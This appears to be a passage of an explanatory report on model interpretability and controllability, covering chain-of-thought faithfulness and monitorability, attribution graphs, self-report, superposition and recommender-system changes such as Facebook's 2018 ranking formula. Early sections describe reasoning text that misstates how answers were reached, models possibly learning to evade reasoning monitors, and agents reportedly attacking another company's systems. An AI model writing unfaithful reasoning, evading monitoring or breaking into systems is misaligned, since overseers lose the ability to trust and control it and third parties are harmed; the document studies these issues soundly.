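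*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the hint test to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, which depended more on training method than on model size. The rates also depend on the classifier used to detect acknowledgments, a problem that *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines.

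In other tests, researchers cut the reasoning text short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer despite a wrong step, it probably didn't depend on that step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes one such study, in which corrupting a step no longer affected the answer beyond 70–85% of the way through the text.

### Reasoning text in the models of 2026

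Reports on the newest large models suggest that their reasoning text may be becoming less informative. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what three leading developers had published by mid-October. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning text, compared with earlier models. It also found that the text was less faithful in some situations and that the model could complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

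The other two developers reported more mixed results. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models but considered the new model's reasoning text legible and informative. Anthropic's audits still found unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. Developers mostly ran these tests themselves and measured different things, so nobody can use the results to rank the models.

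Davies and Bearman point out that no single test finds every kind of unfaithful text. A hint test can reveal a justification the model produced after settling on an answer. It may miss text that the model needs as working space but that doesn't describe the work. Models might also learn to evade monitoring of their reasoning.

### Building an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of some of the steps by which a model arrived at one token of its output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in six steps:

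1. They train a replacement for the model's feed-forward networks. It reproduces the networks' outputs from features much like those of a sparse autoencoder. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for each token.
2. They run the replacement on one prompt. Wherever it differs from the original model they add a correction, and they copy the original's attention patterns, so the final output matches exactly.
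3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. They remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
5. They label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group features that play the same role.
6. They change some of these features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

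In step 3, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. Suppose the features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" each have an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 1.5, so each contributes 3. A later feature that becomes active only when the total contribution is above 4 will respond to the two together (6) but not to either alone (3), like one entry in an addition table.

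Step 6 is necessary because the replacement may reach the same output by a different route. For 36 + 59, the researchers reversed the activations of the "ends in 6" features. The last-digit route weakened and the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact, as the graph predicted, but the graph did not show exactly how the last-digit route would fail. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends as 9 + 9 would. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

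Lindsey and colleagues also used a graph to check reasoning text. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply cos(23423) by 5 and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. The true cosine is about 0.755, so someone who checked the step with a calculator might have thought the model had calculated the cosine and rounded it.

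The researchers confirmed this by changing the suggested answer, and the model's reasoning arrived at the new number each time. In an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the model actually computed the square root of 64 and reached the right answer regardless of the hint. The written reasoning could look equally convincing in both cases, and only the experiments showed the difference.

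### How much a graph covers

Ameisen and colleagues found that, for a small 18-layer model, the replacement without corrections chose the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases. The cases were harder than average because the researchers included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly but without high confidence.

A graph's *completeness score* measures how much of the input to its important parts comes from features instead of unexplained corrections. The stricter *replacement score* measures how much influence runs all the way from the prompt to the output through features. A representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

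Making a graph easier to read lowers its coverage further. The researchers simplified the graph for one prompt, about an acronym, to four different sizes:

| Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The original graphs also don't show why a model attends to one word and not another. In the cosine problem, the graph showed how the model used the suggested answer but not why. Anthropic's researchers later developed a way to add attention to the graphs.

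Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Reading a graph also takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Each graph explains one token, so at two hours each, a person would need 200 hours to go through a reply of 100 tokens. At that rate nobody could routinely check a chatbot's answers, though many of the graphs would overlap and better tools could speed up the work.

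### What a model can put into words

Attribution graphs showed that one explanation was wrong. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic's researchers published in July, may help to explain which parts of its processing a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

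Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the words the model later produces, averaged over 1,000 prompts. If strengthening one direction in the activation raised the score for "soccer" by 0.2 in one context and 0.4 in another, its average effect would be 0.3. Averaging picks out directions that make a word available in general, not just in one sentence. The researchers use the term *J-space* for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can account for.

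In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's internal representation of a concept into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

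The model doesn't need the J-space for everything. Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages in Spanish and other languages, then exchanged one language's direction for another's. For a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" had these effects:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
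| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into the passage | Detected | Detected |

"Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all four tasks, but it affected only the first two. A model could therefore truthfully report that it had represented the language as Spanish, even though that representation did not affect how it continued the passage.

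The researchers found a similar result with line lengths. When the model continued a text with lines of equal length, it broke them at about the right column without any numbers appearing in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. Swapping the numbers changed the answer to 65 but didn't move the line break. If someone asked why the line ended where it did, "because it has 46 characters" might be correct, but the model would have produced that number by a different process from the one that placed the break.

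The model that said it "carried the 1" may be unable to report how it adds two numbers because the method runs outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and they studied newer models than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their arithmetic results are more encouraging than that example. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in its J-space in the right order, so a model might be able to report the stages of a calculation but not how it computed each one.

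Some self-reports depend on a model's internal state. Researchers told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then added a direction to those activations, such as the one for "lightning", while it processed the user's message. In most trials, the model named the concept they had added. It couldn't have found that answer in the prompt or in text about how models work.

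The Jacobian lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings from the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise, so a model may be able to report something that doesn't appear in the J-space. Outsiders have begun to examine the work. *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the findings with a theory of consciousness that inspired the research. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and their findings about self-report don't depend on the answer.

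### The case for imperfect explanations

An explanation can be useful even if it omits most of the computation. Every model tested in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gave explanations that helped other models predict its behaviour. The explanations corrected between 11% and 36.5% of the predictions that had been wrong without them. For example, raising a predicting model's accuracy from 70% to 80% would correct a third of its errors. The result also held when the predicting models read reasoning text instead of explanations written for users.

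This doesn't contradict the addition example. Someone who believes the model carries the 1 will correctly predict its answer to 37 + 59. They will go wrong only when predicting what happens if a researcher suppresses the "ends in 6" features. A user may never need to predict that, but an operator with the same belief who wants to repair the model's arithmetic would look for a step that doesn't exist.

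Reasoning text can also expose a problem even when it is incomplete. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that monitoring its agents' reasoning text would probably have caught the agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but the monitoring wasn't running. One sentence about breaking into another company's systems is enough to raise an alarm, though the absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

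People's accounts of their own choices also have gaps, as did those of the doctors Clancey questioned about MYCIN's rules. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that the brain adjusts posture and controls breathing mostly without a person's awareness. Since nobody could fully explain their own decisions, it would be unreasonable to reject a model's explanation just because it is incomplete. But this comparison doesn't show that models are as reliable as people.

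A model's explanation is easier to test than a person's because an operator can rerun the model on the same case with one detail changed. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan application and cites the applicant's low income. Because its answers vary, the operator runs the application ten times and gets nine rejections. Ten runs with double the income give eight rejections, but ten with the original income and a different postcode give only two. The operator has good reason to think that the postcode mattered more than the income, even without knowing how the model used it.

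## Why learned models resist targeted change

An operator who finds that a model relies on applicants' postcodes may want to reduce that reliance without changing anything else. This is harder in some kinds of system than in others. The table compares nine of the cases described so far.

| System | Unit of adjustment | Typical side effect | Best available explanation | Cost of one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
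| MYCIN | One rule | Other conclusions that use the same fact also change | Trace of the rules that ran | An expert reads a few rules and writes one |
| XCON | One rule | Unchanged rules run in a different order | Trace of the rules that ran | A programmer checks for interference among thousands of rules |
| MovieLens tags | One tag's score | Qualities that often accompany the tag become rarer too | The terms of the tag sum, if the sum sets the ranking | Seconds, once the tag scores exist |
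| Collaborative filtering | A rating, click or button | Scores of items the user never rated change | The past ratings without which the item would not have appeared | One press, though users may have to repeat it |
| X feed | A scoring weight or rule | Every viewer gets the same change | Trace that ends at predicted probabilities | Minutes for a scoring weight, retraining for a prediction |
| OneRec | A reward used in training | Invalid identifiers, or higher rewards without more use of the app | Past views without which the video would not have appeared | Further training and a live test |
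| Text and image generators | The words of a prompt | Unrequested attributes change | Comparison of outputs after changing one phrase | Several attempts, with no guarantee |
| Grok and GPT-4o | System prompt or training data | Behaviour changes on unrelated subjects | Comparison of outputs after removing one instruction or dataset | Minutes for a prompt, about a day for GPT-4o's rollback |
| Edited or steered language models | One fact or direction | Related facts stay the same, or answers lose relevance | Attribution graph confirmed by experiments | A short calculation, then tests of many other answers |

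A person can work out in advance what else a change to a few rules or a tag formula could affect. When learned parameters determine the result, people usually have to make the change and then check what else it affected. There are five main arguments for why, and each faces a serious objection.

### Behaviour has no single location

A programmer can find a rule in a program and delete it. A learned model uses the same parameters for many behaviours, and it can pack more features into its activations than they can keep separate. If it does both, an operator can't change how the model handles one feature without altering parts that also serve others.

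If a layer computes 1,000 numbers for each token, at most 1,000 directions in the space of those numbers can be at right angles to each other. A model that represents more than 1,000 features as directions must therefore let some of them overlap, which is called *superposition*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it by training small networks to store five invented features in two numbers. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

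Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a smaller example that shows why training would produce such an arrangement. Let a single number h store two features:

h = f₁ − f₂

Each f is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. A positive h means that the first feature is present, and a negative h means that the second is. The network reads both correctly unless they are present together and cancel out. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, both appear in one input out of 10,000. A network that stored only the first feature would miss the second in one input out of 100.

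The cost appears when somebody tries to change one feature. Suppose a model's direction for "gambling" is (1, 0) and its direction for "card games" is (0.3, 0.954). Both have a length of 1, and the cosine between them is 0.3. The model reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. If an operator adds 10 times the gambling direction, the reading for gambling rises by 10 and the reading for card games rises by

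10 × (1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.954) = 3

Subtracting it lowers them by the same amounts, so a request for less gambling also removes some bridge and chess-club card nights.

A better arrangement of directions can reduce the overlap but can't eliminate it. With d features in m dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine whose size is at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this is about 0.03. If the overlap were spread evenly, pushing one feature by 10 would move each of the other 9,999 by about 0.3.

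However, the operator can push in a direction that raises gambling without changing card games. Subtracting 0.3 times the card-games direction from the gambling direction gives a new direction at right angles to card games, and a push of about 11 times this new direction raises gambling by 10. In 1,000 dimensions, the operator could protect up to 999 other features this way, though protecting more of them generally requires a larger push. The operator also needs to know which features to protect and what their directions are, and some of the remaining 9,000 will still move.

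Small movements may not matter, because later layers can filter them out. Elhage and colleagues think it is "very unclear" how far their results apply to real networks. Superposition makes some side effects unavoidable inside a crowded layer, but experiments are needed to determine how much of them reaches the output.

### Attributes that occur together

A training program can separate two attributes only if the data contains examples that have one without the other. Many attributes nearly always occur together, so the model may learn them as one. In that case, adjusting either will affect both.

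*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous, so ink predicted cancer in the training photographs. The doctors may also have known things that the photographs didn't show, in which case the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink, even though there would be no ink if the model saw patients before the doctor did. Training on more photographs of the same kind wouldn't stop the model from relying on it.

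Even when the data contains some exceptions, it may not contain enough. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a parameter and adds the results, estimating the separate effects of two inputs with a correlation of 0.95 takes about ten times as many examples as it would if they were uncorrelated. Shi and colleagues review an experiment on a model of medical recordings in which researchers couldn't suppress either age or disease without affecting the other.

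One could reply that this is a fault in the data, which people can correct, and another experiment that Shi and colleagues review supports this. Researchers used the small language model Pythia-70M to build a classifier that recognises people's professions, and trained it on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. When they tested it on balanced data, its accuracy was 24.4% for the combination of profession and gender on which it did worst. A classifier trained on balanced data scored 91.9% on the same measure.

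The researchers also repaired the biased classifier without balanced data. They identified 67 features that influenced its answers, and a person read examples of each and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the worst group rose to 76.0%, and to 89.0% once they retrained the final step of the classifier. When they switched off 55 features at random instead, accuracy for that group was 24.4%. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to only 50.0%, but retraining then raised it to 92.9%.

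So operators can sometimes separate attributes that the training data linked. This case was favourable because there was one known unwanted cue and two possible professions. An operator who doesn't know that ink or gender is the problem can't look for it or collect data that breaks the link.

### Many models fit the same data

Training improves a score that a computer can calculate, such as how well the model predicts clicks. That score stands in for what people want, which might be a feed they are glad to have read. If many different models achieve the same score, factors unrelated to the behaviour people care about determine which one training produces. D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*.

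If every betting post in the training data appeared at night, one model might learn to recognise betting vocabulary and another might learn to use the time of day. They would do equally well on test posts from the same source, but would disagree about a betting post at noon. Ordinary testing can't distinguish them because it uses the same kind of data as training.

To see how common this is, D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records, varying only choices that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed. In each field, the models did about equally well on ordinary tests but differed on *stress tests*, which check particular behaviours under changed conditions. These differences distinguish underspecification from the problem with the ink, because if the data forced every accurate model to use the ink,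 identically trained models should all fail in the same way.

An operator who retrains a model to reduce gambling posts may also change how it treats other subjects, even if the new examples didn't involve them. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case, in which examples of insecure code did not specify how the model should behave on other tasks. To tell whether a difference comes from the adjustment or just from the new random seed, the operator would have to train several models with the adjustment and several without it.

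But having many equally accurate models can also help the operator, because one of them may behave as the operator wants. D'Amour and colleagues' findings suggest that enforcing desirable behaviour need not reduce ordinary test performance. Operators can check for that behaviour with their stress tests, such as comparing results across groups of people, testing on data from another source, or changing one detail of an input.

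This works for behaviours that someone has thought to specify. "Show fewer betting posts" and "keep the number of football posts the same" are both easy to test. But "change nothing else" covers an unlimited number of behaviours, and any list of tests will miss most of them.

### Changing anything changes everything

Training sets a learned model's parameters jointly, so how the model uses one input depends on its other inputs. When an operator changes, adds or removes an input and retrains the model, its use of all the others may change too. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applies it both to models that operators retrain from scratch and to models that keep learning while they run.

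A linear model shows how it happens. Suppose a feed predicts a viewer's interest in an author from past likes (L) and past replies (R), both scaled to have the same spread:

interest = 0.6L + 0.2R

Engineers decide that likes have too much influence and remove them. If the correlation between likes and replies is 0.5, retraining gives replies a new parameter:

0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5

Replies now count two and a half times as much as before, although nobody asked for that, because the retrained model uses them partly as a substitute for the missing likes. Someone who often argues with an author but never likes their posts will see more of that author.

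"Everything" is an overstatement, though, because the parameter for replies would stay at 0.2 if likes and replies were uncorrelated. The engineers could also keep it at 0.2 by not refitting it. The part of the squared error caused by removing likes would then be a third larger than after refitting, which might be acceptable in exchange for a predictable change. If nobody retrains the model, none of its parameters change. Changing one viewer's history then affects the calculation for that viewer, but not how the model uses history in general.

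In this example, an engineer can also calculate the side effect before making the change. This is impractical in a large model, where inputs influence each other through many layers. The CACE principle is best understood as a warning to check everything after retraining, because few inputs in real data are completely unrelated.

### People adapt, and retraining absorbs their response

As with X's reply weight, an operator can calculate how a new formula would reorder today's posts, but not how people will respond. Publishers make more of whatever does well under the new formula, and the next model learns from users' reactions to those posts.

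Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) is unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal papers to American authorities. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that Facebook never really worked out why. Facebook made the change partly to reverse this decline, but emphasised a different purpose in public. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, described it as a shift towards connecting with people and away from "consuming media in isolation".

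Facebook put together the first version of the formula in just over a month, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and used experiments to estimate how likes and comments affected people's willingness to post. These were the main scoring weights at launch:

| Interaction | Points |
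|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment needed at least five different words or word parts to count as significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for the relationship between the people, for example 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. According to the announcement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Facebook Will Show Less Content From Publishers & Brands In News Feed* (2018), the feed would predict which posts people might want to discuss with friends and show them higher up.

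Suppose that interactions between friends count in full. A holiday photo with 40 likes from friends earns 40 points. A provocative post with 2 likes, 4 angry reactions and 4 significant comments, all from strangers, earns

(2 + 4 × 5 + 4 × 30) × 0.3 = 42.6

An argument between a few strangers can therefore count for more than the approval of 40 friends. Before the launch, one employee asked on an internal message board whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, and colleagues answered that it might.

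By Facebook's own measures, the change partly worked. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when the company surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

Publishers had already begun to respond. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He cited a BuzzFeed post about things white people say, which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the matter, but Facebook's own researchers reported in November 2018 that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts had more negative comments. They also examined 13 other popular sites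 and found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed.

Political parties adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These accounts come from the parties themselves, which had a reason to blame Facebook for their campaigns. According to a study of local party pages in the United States, reported in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, the change may have doubled the total shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, though the researchers acknowledged that the cause was difficult to establish.

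Facebook's researchers traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", which raised a post's ranking if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share it. In early tests on civic and health posts, reducing this component limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz report that Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but didn't want to launch it if it significantly reduced MSI.

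The company also kept revising the weight of the angry reaction. At launch, "angry" counted the same as "love". By December 2019 it was worth four likes, and Facebook later reduced it to 1.5. Internal studies had found that angry and "haha" reactions were especially common on misinformation. In July 2020, staff choosing between 0 and 0.5 for "angry" asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public. They proposed 0, and the company planned the change for around 1 October.

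For a post with 100 likes and 200 angry reactions from friends, the effect on the formula is easy to calculate:

| Points for "angry" | Total |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 900 |
| 1.5 | 400 |
| 0 | 100 |

The effect on anger in the feed is harder to predict. If comments kept their value from the launch, a significant comment from an angry friend would still earn 30 points. Publishers who had learned to provoke people would have no reason to stop, and a model trained on data from the years in between would have learned from the posts they wrote under the old formula. Outsiders can't easily separate these effects. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) points out that algorithms and users' behaviour influence each other, and that platforms often introduce changes gradually and around major events such as elections.

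Rule-based systems can have the same problems. People chose Facebook's point values by hand, and publishers would study a purely rule-based formula just as closely. A learned model makes the effect stronger because it can find the people most likely to respond to a provocative post and then learn from their responses. Not every obstacle was technical. Facebook's staff had identified a narrower change to reshares, but management was reluctant to extend it for fear of losing engagement. A company spokesman also denied that a ranking change could be the source of divisions that had been growing for decades.

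### How well the contrast with rules holds up

XCON showed that written rules become entangled once there are thousands of them, while some learned models are small enough to read. A system's size and design may therefore matter as much as whether people or a training program set its behaviour.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks aren't. He distinguishes several meanings of "interpretable". According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), one kind of transparency he describes concerns whether a person can grasp the whole model, and another concerns whether each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

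A linear model with 10,000 inputs would fail the first test, because a person doing one multiplication per second would need almost three hours to work through a single prediction. It might also fail the second test. In the earlier example, the parameter for replies changed from 0.2 to 0.5 when likes were no longer available, so neither number simply measures how much replies matter. A compact neural network could be easier to understand than such a model or a rule base the size of XCON's.

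Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for decisions in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare, instead of building an opaque model and then trying to explain it. Readable models are about as accurate as opaque ones on some tasks with tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or the number of previous convictions. Using an opaque model for such a task reduces the operator's control with little or no gain in accuracy.

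*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that opaque models are ever necessary for high-stakes decisions, and objects that most people who use machine learning don't even try to build a readable alternative. But it also says the field developed for low-stakes uses, such as online advertising and handwriting recognition. The success of readable models on tabular data doesn't show that one could write an essay, or rank posts from their text and a long sequence of clicks as well as a large model can.

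### Named attributes inside a learned model

A *concept bottleneck model* is designed to combine learning with the control that tags offer. One part predicts named concepts from the input, and another predicts the answer from those concepts. In a feed, the concepts might be "gambling", "football" and "humour". If the model wrongly predicted "gambling" for a post, an operator could set that concept to zero, which would change the post's final score.

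*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested such corrections on an osteoarthritis dataset. Replacing just two of the model's predicted concepts with the correct values reduced its typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on the scale it was predicting. Corrections helped less in a version that combined the concepts linearly, although the two versions were about equally accurate before correction. Predicting the concepts and the final answer accurately therefore didn't guarantee that users could control the result.

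This design requires people to choose the concepts and label training examples with them, as Pandora's analysts do for songs. A concept's value can also carry information about other things, a problem called leakage. If the model gives "gambling" a value of 0.83 for posts with a joke and 0.79 for posts without one, the second part can use the difference to detect humour. Changing the value for gambling would then also change what the model infers about humour.

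Forcing each concept to be either present or absent reduces leakage but discards useful information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) compared models with such strict concepts to its own, which keep graded values and penalise extra information during training. The strict models started with much lower accuracy, improved slowly over the first few corrections, and became highly accurate only after users had corrected a large share of the concepts. The paper's own models became more accurate with each group of corrected concepts.

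Some models partly bypass their concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests for this by entering both right and wrong concept values. If a model's answer depends on the concepts, wrong values should make it worse. The paper's proposed design lost more accuracy under wrong values than a more flexible design did, which suggests that it relied more on its concepts. The paper also considers another explanation, that the proposed design might have lost more accuracy because its bottleneck could carry more information.

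Concept bottlenecks make it easier to change how a learned model handles concepts chosen in advance, but they help little with a request nobody anticipated, such as one for fewer posts that make gambling seem glamorous.

### Limits of principle and limits of present tools

Some of these limits hold whatever tool an operator uses. For example, features overlap in a crowded layer, and data in which two attributes always occur together lacks the information needed to tell them apart. But the operator may be able to change these conditions. A wider layer has room for more separate directions, and new examples can include one attribute without the other. Both cost money, and the wider layer would also have to be trained to use the extra room.

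Other failures come from the current methods for finding and changing features. Sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty for using many features at once, which can leave gaps in what a feature responds to. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", because a separate feature for that word responded instead. An operator who switched off the first feature would leave "short" unaffected. The gap doesn't prove that the model itself treats "short" differently from other words beginning with S.

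The penalty can also split one feature into many. In an artificial dataset with two true features, a random collection of 1,000 features scored better on the autoencoder's objective than the best collection of two. An operator looking for a "gambling" feature might therefore find dozens of fragments and be unable to tell from the score whether the model or the autoencoder had split the feature.

Labels can also mislead. In a study of the language model BERT, people looked for a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated either a real coordinate of the model or a random direction. They found one in 80% of cases for real coordinates and 82% for random directions, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sentences. A convincing label such as "gambling" is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction for gambling, and an operator should check by changing the direction and looking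 at the output.

When a different method works better on the same model, at least part of the earlier failure was due to the method. Shi and colleagues give an example from image generators, where researchers multiplied autoencoder features by negative numbers to erase unwanted concepts. This left visible damage in between 43% and 61% of images, compared with 1–2% for the unmodified generators. With one of the erasure methods, the researchers then used the features only to find the affected parts of the image and replaced the activations there. The share of damaged images fell from 57% to 16.3%, which suggests that much of the damage came from how the researchers had changed the activations. The remaining damage could come from the new method or from concepts that overlap in the model, and this experiment can't show which.
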